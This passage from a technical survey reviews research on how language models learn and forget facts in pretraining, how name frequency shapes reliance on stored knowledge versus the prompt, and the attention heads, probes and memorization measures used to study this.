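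The loss between encounters followed a regular curve. Let R(t) be the share of the total gain in log probability that remains t steps after the last peak. Then

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁),

where a measures how fast the gain fades. For exact sentences from the repeated passages, a was 0.25 in the version of OLMo-7B that had trained on 500 billion tokens. Each tenfold increase in t therefore costs about a quarter of the original gain, so the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

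If the line continues, the whole gain disappears after roughly 105 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues use such estimates to argue for a learnability threshold, the longest interval between encounters at which a fact can still accumulate. In a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, a fact stated 1,000 times appears every 2 billion tokens on average, so its probability keeps growing, but a fact stated ten times appears every 200 billion tokens, so the model loses each gain before it sees the fact again, however long training continues.

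The threshold of 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 training steps, is an extrapolation, because the group followed the passages for only about 1,500 steps after the last repetition. The estimate also depends on the training settings, and falls to about 3 billion tokens with batches one-sixteenth as large. The strongest recent models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all the facts in the test, even those from little-read Wikipedia pages, so few of those facts can lie beyond the threshold for models of that size.

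### Varied wording and uneven exposure

Ten identical copies of a passage raised the probability more than ten paraphrases did, but the gain from copies tended to fade faster. By the end of the measurements, the two sets of passages were about level. The difference in fading was small. At 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for copies and 0.21 for paraphrases when the test used exact sentences, and 0.25 and 0.23 when it used reworded ones.

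Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and found that a model could reliably extract a stored fact only if its training text had expressed the fact in varied ways. A model trained on a single fixed wording can learn to reproduce a biography without being able to answer a question about the person.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted these biographies to find out when recall develops. Each invented person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. Their standard model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They tested each person's facts in sentence patterns the model had not seen for that person, to rule out repetition of the training text.

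Learning went through three phases. The model first learned how common each answer was across the whole population. Its predictions then stopped improving, at the level expected from using these overall frequencies without any information about individuals. It began to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

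The plateau probably occurs because the model has to develop a general mechanism for getting from a name to a stored fact before it can store facts efficiently. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, which determine how information moves between tokens, the plateau disappeared.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Each person's frequency was proportional to 1/rank^α, so α = 0 gives everyone equal exposure and larger values give more exposure to the top-ranked people. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 shortened the plateau most. Frequent repetition of a few people apparently helps the model build the recall mechanism, which then works for everyone else. After the plateau, however, unequal exposure slows learning because the rarest people take the longest to learn. Training on a small group first and then on everyone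 equally left the model with more knowledge than either fixed distribution in the comparison.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that adding "celebrities", people with many biographies, helped in a similar setting. These results complicate the frequency-of-exposure hypothesis. How well a model recalls facts about an obscure person may depend partly on how often its training text mentions other people, because those mentions help build the mechanism that recall requires.

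As soon as the model began to recall facts, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. When it was then trained on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

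Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, found similar instability in three existing models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models further on updated versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places, and asked ten questions about each person or place. They counted an entity as learned once the model's average score on its questions reached 60%. Scores for frequent entities repeatedly reached 60% and then fell below it, while scores for rare entities seldom reached it. They conclude that earlier exposure determines whether a model can learn new facts about an entity.

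Their average scores support this conclusion less strongly. At the best point in training, OLMo-7B had improved by 7 points on frequent entities and 9 points on rare ones. The gains for frequent and rare entities were also nearly equal in the two Llama models. But OLMo had started at about 49% for frequent entities and 33% for rare ones, so a similar improvement left more of the rare entities below the 60% threshold. Some of the apparent difference in learning may therefore come from where the threshold was set.

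### When a relation becomes linearly readable

Repeated exposure also seems to change the form in which a model represents a fact. Inside the network, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The linear formula that Merullo and colleagues tested takes the hidden state of a subject, such as a musician, to the state from which the model produces the answer, such as an instrument:

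o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the subject's state, o is the state that yields the answer, and W and b are fixed for the whole relation. The group estimated W and b from eight examples. They then used the formula to edit a subject's state, for instance to make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. If such edits worked more than 90% of the time, they considered the relation almost perfectly linear.

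Relations generally passed this test once their subjects and answers had occurred together in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference. Relations with enough co-occurrences were already linear in versions of OLMo trained on only 41 billion tokens.

A model can recall a fact without this linear structure. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data. Given five examples in the prompt, the model still named the right constellation 84% of the time, though only 44% of the edits worked.

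The evidence is correlational because Merullo and colleagues counted co-occurrences in existing training data and did not vary them. Relations that differ in frequency also differ in other ways. For example, a country's largest city may come up in more varied sentences than a star's constellation, or the relation between country and city may be easier to represent. Either difference could produce linear structure and also be associated with high counts.

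The correlation is still strong enough to help estimate what a model was trained on. Measures of linearity from OLMo predicted how often answers occurred in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for predictions from the models' probabilities and accuracy alone.

### Why the same training teaches reading from the prompt

An article about a scientist might mention her birthplace in its first paragraph and again near the end. The model has to predict the city from its weights or guess the first time, but it can copy the city from the earlier text the second time. Copying makes the prediction more accurate, so training strengthens the weights that make copying possible, without needing labeled examples.

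Copying is especially useful for facts that the weights don't contain. Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that the distribution of training data affects whether a network learns from its input, from its weights or from both. A network could do both when the data was Zipfian, meaning that a few categories were very common and most were rare. But these networks classified items rather than generating text, so the result might not apply to language models.

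Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, took up this question with models that predict the next token. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major, and wrote several differently worded biographies for each. They then trained an eight-layer model from scratch on different arrangements of these biographies. During training, they repeatedly gave it three tests:

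- In the recall test, the model had to complete a sentence about a person from its training data, with no biography in the prompt.
- In the context test, the prompt contained the biography of a new person along with those of two others, and the model had to pick out the right fact.
- In the conflict test, the prompt contained a biography of a known person with altered facts, and the researchers recorded whether the model gave the original answer or the altered one.

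The sentence patterns in the tests did not appear in the training biographies, so a model could not pass by completing a familiar string of words.

| Training documents | Use of context for new people | Answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One biography per person | Does not develop | From the weights |
| Two biographies per person | Develops before recall | From the prompt |
| Two biographies, 1% of facts altered in the first | Develops, then falls to 31.5% | From the prompt at first, later from the weights |
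| The same, with a few people very common and most rare | 84.0% at the end | From the weights for common people, from the prompt for rare ones |

Recall developed in all four arrangements, though in the last one it was much stronger for people whose names were common in the training data. Only that arrangement produced a model that could use both recall and context, and that used one or the other depending on how well it had learned the person's facts.

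When a document contained two biographies of the same person, the model could copy facts from the first to predict the second. Each of these documents covered three people, with all six biographies in random order. Copying the most recent university or city would often be wrong, so the model had to find the biography of the right person. Context use developed before recall, probably because the same copying method works for every person, whereas recall requires learning each person's facts separately.

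With clean repetition, however, the model followed the prompt in conflicts even when it had learned the original facts almost perfectly. Without a biography in the prompt, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.998. Training had not taught it to favor these memorized facts in a conflict, because the earlier paragraph had always been right.

*Inconsistency* between the biographies created a reason to rely on the weights. The researchers replaced some facts in the earlier biography with random alternatives and left the later one correct. If 1% of the facts are wrong, copying can be right at most about 99% of the time. Once recall is more accurate than that, relying on the weights gives better predictions. As the model's recall improved, its answers in conflicts shifted toward the facts stored in its weights.

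The shift made the model worse at using the context to answer questions about new people. Since it could eventually recall the facts of everyone in its training data, copying was of little further use. By the end, it answered only 31.5% of the context questions correctly. The score fell to 16.8% with 5% of the facts altered and to 14.1% with 10% altered.

*A skewed distribution* kept the model copying from context. In this version, a person's frequency was proportional to 1/rank, so the most common 5% of people account for about 74% of all appearances and the least common 5% for less than half a percent. The model couldn't learn the rare people well enough to rely on recall, so information about them in the context still helped. Context accuracy rose to 84.0% with 1% of the facts altered, 63.9% with 5% and 57.4% with 10%.

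This result supports the idea that a model relies more on its weights when a name is common. Kim and colleagues assigned the frequencies themselves, so we know that frequency caused the difference. For rare people, the model sometimes followed the altered biography even when it could recall the original fact without a biography, so having a fact in its weights was not enough to make the model prefer it.

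Frequency had this effect only when the training documents also contained errors. When the documents were skewed but always consistent, the model gave the original answer for common people in 19.5% of conflicts and the altered answer in 69.5%. With 1% of the facts altered during training, it gave the original answer in 97% and the altered one in less than 2%. For a name's frequency to make a model resist a contradictory prompt, the model also has to learn that text can be wrong.

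The amount of skew matters too. With frequencies closer to equal (α = 0.5), context use declined during training. With a much stronger skew (α = 2), recall failed to develop because most people appeared too rarely. Recall also failed to develop with 100,000 or 200,000 people instead of 50,000. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, but the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues found could also explain it. The plateau lasts longer with more people, so training may have ended before the model got past it.

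The three conditions are therefore necessary in this setup, not for language models in general. Other properties of real text might have the same effects. For example, if new people kept appearing in the text, copying from context could remain useful even if everyone appeared equally often.

### Changing how often a model sees a name or fact

Two further experiments vary exposure in models that process ordinary language. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, varied how often a person's name appeared with an institution. They invented 50 pairs of people and trained three existing models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 40 short sentences per person. One person in each pair appeared more often with institution F and the other more often with institution B. The stronger association appeared in 2 to 28 of the 40 sentences and the weaker one always in 2. The remaining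 sentences stated a neutral fact.

The test prompt contained biographies of two people and asked which one fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so only other facts in the prompt could identify the right person. The experiment measured how much the model's preference for the wrong person increased when training had linked that person to the shared institution. The scores are differences in average log probability per token.

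| Model | 2 sentences | 15 sentences | 28 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

A more frequent association had a larger effect in every model, and the trend was positive in each of the nine training runs. The strength of the trend varied widely, with a fitted slope of 0.531 for Ministral and 0.054 for Llama. Every person appeared in exactly 40 sentences, so the frequency of the name alone cannot explain the result. The number of times the name appeared with a fact did vary, and this influenced the model even though the prompt contained everything it needed to answer.

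The experiment updated only the last four blocks of layers and the final normalization layer of finished models, in two passes over 4,000 sentences. Ordinary pretraining spreads repetitions of a fact across billions of tokens, so the gains from one repetition can fade before the next. The scores also measure preference, which can shift without changing the model's answer. Tong and colleagues therefore showed that the frequency of an association can shift this preference, but their slopes don't estimate how large the shift would be after normal pretraining.

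Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, made a more drastic change by hiding names throughout pretraining. Software replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184, which stayed the same within a document but not between documents. A model could therefore learn that someone mentioned at the start of an article reappeared at the end, but could not link facts about that person across articles. The software left dates and numbers in place and missed an estimated 10–13% of names.

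The group trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the text with labels. Most pairs trained on 2.5 billion tokens, very little by current standards, and the group trained all models further on each test's own examples. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter pair's results on factual questions (LAMA, SQuAD and Natural Questions) and on checking claims (FEVER).

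| Test | Ordinary pretraining | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no passage | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| SQuAD, no passage | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| LAMA, with passage | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| SQuAD, with passage | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| Natural Questions, with passage | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| FEVER, with passage (F1 score) | 87.5 | 94.9 |

With names hidden, the models answered almost no questions correctly without a passage, but they did better when given one. The smallest model gained less, going from 4.0% to 4.1% on Natural Questions. When a search system supplied the passages, hiding names raised the scores of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens from 35.7% to 44.9% on Natural Questions (a relative gain of 26%) and from 52.8% to 63.4% on TriviaQA (20%). The relative gain on FEVER was only 6%. The model trained on labels also declined to answer more often, for example on 19% of Natural Questions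 instead of 11%.

The loss of recall comes partly from the test. Cohen and colleagues also replaced names with labels in the questions, and restored the names only in the output. A model cannot answer a question about the birthplace of PERSON1 without a passage, whatever its weights contain. Labels may also make reading easier, because the same short string appears in the question and the passage. Cohen and colleagues report that their results held up when they varied the use of labels at test time, and that randomly masking or shuffling names during pretraining brought only small improvements. Still, the models in the main comparison differ both in what they learned and in what they read at test time.

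### What small models can show about large ones

Small models take little compute to train, so researchers can retrain them with one property of the data changed and show that the property is sufficient to produce an effect. To find out whether the same thing happens in large models, researchers look for the same sequence of changes in checkpoints saved during their pretraining.

In a 2026 study of entity comparison, Chan and colleagues asked small language models questions such as which of two countries is larger. The models had 163 million parameters and were trained on 1.1 billion tokens, mostly natural text with some artificial comparison sentences. At each stage of pretraining, the researchers tested whether the entities' frequencies, their order in the prompt or the correct values best predicted the model's choices.

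When comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the training text, the model first tended to choose the more frequent country, then the one in a particular position, and finally the larger one. With 0.01% or none, it never learned to compare correctly. When the training text was selected to mention countries about equally often, the model's early preference for the more frequent country was much weaker, and it learned to compare correctly sooner. This shows that the distribution of country mentions affects the phases, although the selection also changed the text's topics.

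Larger OLMo-2 models went through the phases in the same order, without any added comparison sentences. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion-parameter model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where choosing the more frequent entity is usually wrong, so the model was not simply beginning to know the answers.

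Which phases a model reached depended on its size. On country area, the 32-billion-parameter model began to compare correctly after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion, but the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never did. The small experiments predicted the order of the phases, but could not have predicted the size at which a model would learn the task from natural text. For the same reason, we cannot infer from the 1% error rate in Kim and colleagues' experiments how many errors web text must contain to have a similar effect.

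Kim and colleagues also tested their account on checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia and OLMo-7B, using countries and their capitals. Both models learned to use context before they could recall the capitals well. When the prompt conflicted with their weights, both initially followed the prompt, then shifted towards their weights. By the end of training, larger Pythia models relied more on their weights in these conflicts than smaller ones did. The order of these changes agrees with that in the small models, but the test doesn't measure the effect of frequency because it didn't compare common countries with rare ones.

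Post-training can reverse the preference from pretraining. At the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B gave the memorized capital in 87% of conflicts. After training on instructions and responses, it gave the memorized answer in 18% and the capital from the prompt in 78%. For OLMo-7B, the share of memorized answers fell from 55% to 21%. In their small models, Kim and colleagues moved the preference in either direction with 500 more training steps by changing only how often the context was wrong. A finished model may therefore follow the prompt even for a very common name while still storing the fact in its weights.

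## How a name triggers recall inside the network

To find out how a network arrives at "Warsaw" or "London" when the prompt contradicts a fact stored in its weights, researchers record its internal states, change some of them and measure the effect on the answer. This requires full access to the network, so most of the work uses open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Attention heads, feed-forward layers and the residual stream

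Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Every layer adds two updates to each token's hidden state. Attention heads bring in information from the states of earlier tokens. A feed-forward layer then transforms each token's state separately. For token i at layer ℓ,

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ),

where x is the hidden state, a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its feed-forward layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's state to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Because the state is a sum, one can estimate how much a single head added to the logit of "Warsaw".

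Only attention moves information between tokens. In "The capital of Poland is", the network predicts the answer at "is", so attention has to carry information from "Poland" to "is".

### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

A name such as "Guinea-Bissau" takes several tokens. Since attention heads cannot use later tokens, the last token of a name is the first place where the network has the whole name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that attention in the earliest layers of GPT-J has a strong effect at this token, probably because the network combines the pieces of the name there.

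Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that the same token is important for recalling facts. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its hidden states. They ran it again with random noise added to the name, which usually made it answer incorrectly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first run, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

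Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state of the name's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention had more effect at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

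Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the feed-forward layers add to the state of a name's last token. They converted this state into vocabulary scores, as the network does at its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a name appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. If "Poland" works the same way, its state should give high scores to many related words, including "Warsaw".

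The network still has to select the capital. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to other tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking access to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In earlier layers, blocking access to the other words, which state the relation, cut it by 35–45%. The relation "capital of" therefore seems to reach the last token first, and the network then uses it to extract the matching fact from the name's state.

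For 68% of the queries to GPT-2, the attention update in at least one layer extracted the final answer, meaning that the answer was the update's top token. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the model's internal representation of the name, so the attention heads were selecting the fact and not just passing on the most prominent word. Some of these heads also store facts, since a head's weights alone linked the name to the answer in 30% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J.

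This account covers only queries that the models answered correctly, and about a third of those in GPT-2 showed no such extraction by attention. It is also hard to say exactly where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues could insert a false fact, such as the Space Needle being in Paris, by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer, and in one test the edited model produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. But Geva and colleagues cite Hase and others (2023), who changed facts by editing other layers too, so making a layer supply a new answer does not show that the original fact was stored there.

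### Copying "London" from the prompt

When the prompt begins "The capital of Poland is London", the network can also copy its answer from the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) describes a simple version with two attention heads. The first head adds the previous token to each token's state, so the state of "London" includes the fact that it followed "is". When the model later reaches "is" in its own answer, the second head attends to "London" and raises the logit for that token. In real text "is" occurs many times, so a network must also match "capital" and "Poland".

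Li and colleagues proved that one head can perform both this copying step and recall, and that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified network. When a text calls for both, the recalled answer wins if

exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃.

Here C₂ measures how strongly the head attends to the name, and C₄ measures how strongly its weights link the name to the stored answer. C₁ and C₃ are the corresponding strengths for the token to be copied. Li and colleagues expect these values to depend on how many examples the network has seen, which would explain why models rely more on recall for common names. But their proof doesn't test this, because every fact in it is equally frequent. The simplified network also has no feed-forward layers.

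Answering from a longer passage seems to involve more of the network. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 XL invented paragraphs that contradicted known facts, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They adapted the restoration method to groups of states and found that, unlike recall, answering from the paragraph did not depend on a few identifiable places in the network.

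Researchers disagree about what happens to recall while the network uses the prompt. According to *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), early attention to the context suppresses the feed-forward layers at the name's tokens, so the network adds fewer stored facts there. But *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the signals from stored knowledge and from the context mostly travel through different attention heads and remain present together until one outweighs the other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* credits Sun and colleagues (2025) with identifying two causes of failure to use the prompt: copying heads can lose the information from the context while the model writes, and feed-forward layers can overwrite it with stored knowledge.

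### Changing the answer by scaling one head

Yu and colleagues looked for individual heads that favored one of the two capitals. Their method, head attribution, measures what a head adds directly to each answer's logit and subtracts one from the other:

D = (r · W) · u(Warsaw) − (r · W) · u(London).

Here r is the head's output, W is the part of the weights that maps this output into the residual stream, and u is the vector the network uses to score a token. The head favors the memorized answer if D is positive and the in-context answer if D is negative. D does not include the head's indirect effects from changing the input to later layers.

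They applied it to all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, using 100 prompts that the model had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from context. Both sets covered common and rare names equally. From the heads that consistently favored one answer, they chose a memory head in layer 15 and an in-context head in layer 19. They then multiplied the output of one of these two heads by a constant while the model ran.

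Multiplying the memory head by −0.7 had the largest effect. Over the full set of country and city pairs, in-context answers rose from 26% to 86% (the paper's abstract gives 88%), and memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. The negative factor reverses the head's effect rather than just removing it, so the head lowers the logit of "Warsaw" instead of raising it.

Shifting answers toward memory was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of memorized answers only from 43% to 50%, and weakening the in-context head had a similarly small effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough because feed-forward layers hold much of the stored knowledge. A head can only extract what these layers have already added to the name's state. Other heads may also continue to copy "London" when one in-context head is weakened.

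The experiment also suggests that the influence of frequency may pass through the memory head. Without any intervention, Pythia gave the memorized capital more often for countries that were common in its training data. This difference disappeared when the memory head was reversed. It remained when the in-context head was amplified, which hardly helped when the false city was itself a common name. However, with the memory head reversed, only 4% of answers still came from memory, which left little room for a difference between common and rare countries to show.

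The chosen memory head mainly promotes geographical words, so scaling it does not generally control whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset with facts from many fields, memorized and in-context answers both became less common, and other answers became more common.

### Heads that change roles

Li and colleagues found that a head's role can change even when the subject stays the same. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-2b, a small Google model, using two kinds of prompt about capitals. One kind had a single false sentence, as in the Poland example, and the other had a coherent paragraph of false evidence.

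When the context was a single sentence, removing any one of four heads raised the probability of the in-context answer more than removing any other head did. When the context was a paragraph, removing either of two of those four lowered it. For one of these two, removal raised the probability by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. A label such as "memory head" therefore describes what a head does with a certain kind of input. Fouilhé and colleagues describe the move from a sentence to a paragraph as a slight change in the degree of conflict, though a paragraph of evidence differs considerably from one sentence.

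Combining several changes can also undo some of their benefit. With a false paragraph in the prompt, Gemma gave the memorized answer a probability of 0.03. Removing any one of ten heads raised this probability, and the most effective single removal raised it to 0.12. Removing the top three heads together raised it to 0.24, but removing all ten raised it only to 0.14. Later heads depend on what earlier ones add to the residual stream, so removing an early head can change what a later one does.

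Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running the model twice. They saved the outputs of selected heads during an unmodified first run, then added scaled copies of them during the second. The table shows Gemma's average accuracy on six kinds of facts, counting only the true answer as correct.

| Method | No false statement | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
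| Change heads in a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Save outputs, then run again | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

These results weaken the explanation that attention alone cannot restore memorized answers, since the method changes only attention heads. Heads selected using facts about capital cities also worked on facts about athletes, books and companies, whereas Yu and colleagues' single head did not transfer. The stored answers were evidently still recoverable after the model read a false paragraph. This fits the view that both signals remain present, but the added outputs might instead restart recall that the context had suppressed.

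Artificial conflicts may make such control look easier than it is. *Where Knowledge Collides* studied contradictions within the weights by training models on conflicting biographies of invented people and, separately, on contradictory versions of real facts. For each dataset, it trained another model without the contradictions and copied attention activations from that model into the conflicted one. At the best layer, this switched Qwen3-4B's answer in 59% of the synthetic cases and 27% of the real ones. Attention heads specialized for one of the competing facts were also much more common in the synthetic cases. The study found no single circuit that handled every conflict.

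### Common and rare names inside the network

Recall works only if the state of a name's last token identifies the right entity. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of the name this state contains. They took the state from a sentence, inserted it into the model without the sentence, and trained one extra input vector to prompt the model to write out the full name. For "Mandelbrot", which one tokenizer splits into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", the model had to produce all four pieces from the state of "t".

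The best models, including Pythia-6.9B and Microsoft's Phi-2, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Success depended more on how often a name occurred in the Pile, Pythia's training text, than on how many tokens the name had, although common names also tend to be shorter. When Phi-2 also had the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of names, because it could copy those that the internal state did not fully contain. The network can thus often recover a common name from one internal state, but it depends more on earlier tokens for a rare name.

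The models stored names in this way more often than other sequences of tokens. When Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same texts, Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them without the sentence and 19% with it. The scores for names may be too low, because the test counted "New York City" as wrong if the text had "NYC".

These results suggest that frequency could affect recall, because if the state of a rare name doesn't fully identify the entity, the feed-forward layers have less information to use when they add facts. But Morand and colleagues measured whether a model could reproduce a name, not whether it could recall facts about the entity. A model could reproduce a common surname perfectly and still lack the fact that a user asks for.

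### Signals for known and unknown names

Models also have internal signals that distinguish names they can recall facts about from names they cannot. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found these signals using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

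Across all four categories, some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. A small change to a name could switch which kind was active. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature. "20 Angry Men" also activated an unknown-entity feature, but the real film title, *12 Angry Men*, did not. The group found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

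Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Increasing the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The features were already in the model before post-training, which suggests that post-training used an existing signal to teach the model when to decline.

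These features also affect the recall path. The heads that extract facts normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Increasing the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, so the model was less able to retrieve stored facts. These interventions were large, about twice the size of the whole hidden state, and had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter model. The results show that the features can affect recall, but not how much they contribute to an ordinary answer.

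Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude. Claude declines by default when a question is unfamiliar, but "known entity" circuits can override this, as IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* explains. Claude at first declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but began to make up an answer when the researchers artificially added signals of familiarity.

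The override can also happen by mistake. A name that is common in training text might trigger it even if the text rarely stated the fact in question, and the model would then answer with nothing to recall. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments do not establish this, because they sorted names by what the model could answer about them, not by how often the names appeared in training text.

### Predicting the source of an answer

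Researchers use probes, usually simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, to test whether recall and copying leave different traces there. If they do, a probe should be able to identify which one produced an answer.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, gave four models statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft." They recorded whether each model completed the same sentence with its own earlier answer or with the one from the prompt. Probes trained on the models' internal activations predicted which answer a model would use with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even for types of facts the probes had not been trained on. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, at the words stating the relation, such as "is owned by".

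The group also found that subjects occurred more often in the Pile when a model answered from memory than when it followed the prompt. This agrees with the frequency effect, but the Pile is the training corpus of only one of the four models. The probes don't explain the effect, because they show only that certain states and answers occur together.

Monea and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 92.8% accuracy using the effects of restoring parts of the network instead of the hidden states. Measuring these effects requires running the model several times for each prompt, so a probe that needs only the hidden states from a normal run would be more practical for monitoring.

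Boer and colleagues trained their probes on examples built from Wikipedia in which only one source, the model's memory or the passage, could supply the answer, so the two never contradicted each other. They removed an entity's name from the passage if the model already knew the entity and left the name in otherwise. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best probes scored 0.95–0.96 on a measure that averages performance on the two sources, where 1 is perfect. A simpler version was right 94–99.9% of the time on two other sets of questions.

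Some of this success may come from clues in the text. Classifiers that received only the passages, not the models' states, scored 0.65–0.68. The probes also did worse when an unrelated passage contained the right answer, so they could not use the answer's presence as a clue. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex one's to 0.54, close to chance.

A probe would be most useful when the prompt and the weights agree. In such cases, Boer and colleagues' probe attributed 87% of answers to the prompt. This suggests that the probe does more than detect whether a fact is stored in the weights, since all of these facts were. But researchers cannot independently check the individual attributions, because either source would have produced the same words.

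Correctly identifying whether an answer came from memory or the passage does not show that the answer is true. Relying on an irrelevant passage when the model needed its memory raised the risk of an error by up to about 70%, and relying on memory when it needed the passage raised the risk by about 30%. Many answers from the right source were wrong too. Each model needs its own probe, and the method works poorly for answers that don't center on a clearly identifiable name.

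## Measuring how much an answer depends on the prompt

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, but researchers can also measure reliance on the prompt without that access, by changing the prompt and recording what happens to the answer. The simplest measures count answers, while more sensitive ones compare the probabilities of all the answers a model might give.

### The memorization ratio

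Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one passage the United States declares war on Germany in 1917, and in the altered version it declares war on Taiwan. A model that still answers "Germany" when asked whom the US fought has ignored the passage. The memorization ratio summarizes many such cases:

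M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of altered passages after which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share after which it gives the substitute. A ratio of 0 means that the model never kept the original answer, and 1 means that it never adopted the substitute.

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither name. Suppose a model gives the original answer in 20% of conflicts, the substitute in 30% and something else in the rest. Its ratio is 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.4, twice the share of conflicts in which it gave the original answer. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other answers and found that 19 were invented, but eight were different wordings of the original or the substitute, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros. Their scoring missed these eight because it required an exact match.

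The ratio also depends on which questions go into it. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. A model can do this by taking the answer from the passage, so its weights may not hold the answer. The ratio was 29.5% for questions from the model's own training set, but 1.5% for new questions whose answers didn't occur in that set. The second figure may be so low partly because the model had no stored answers to give instead.

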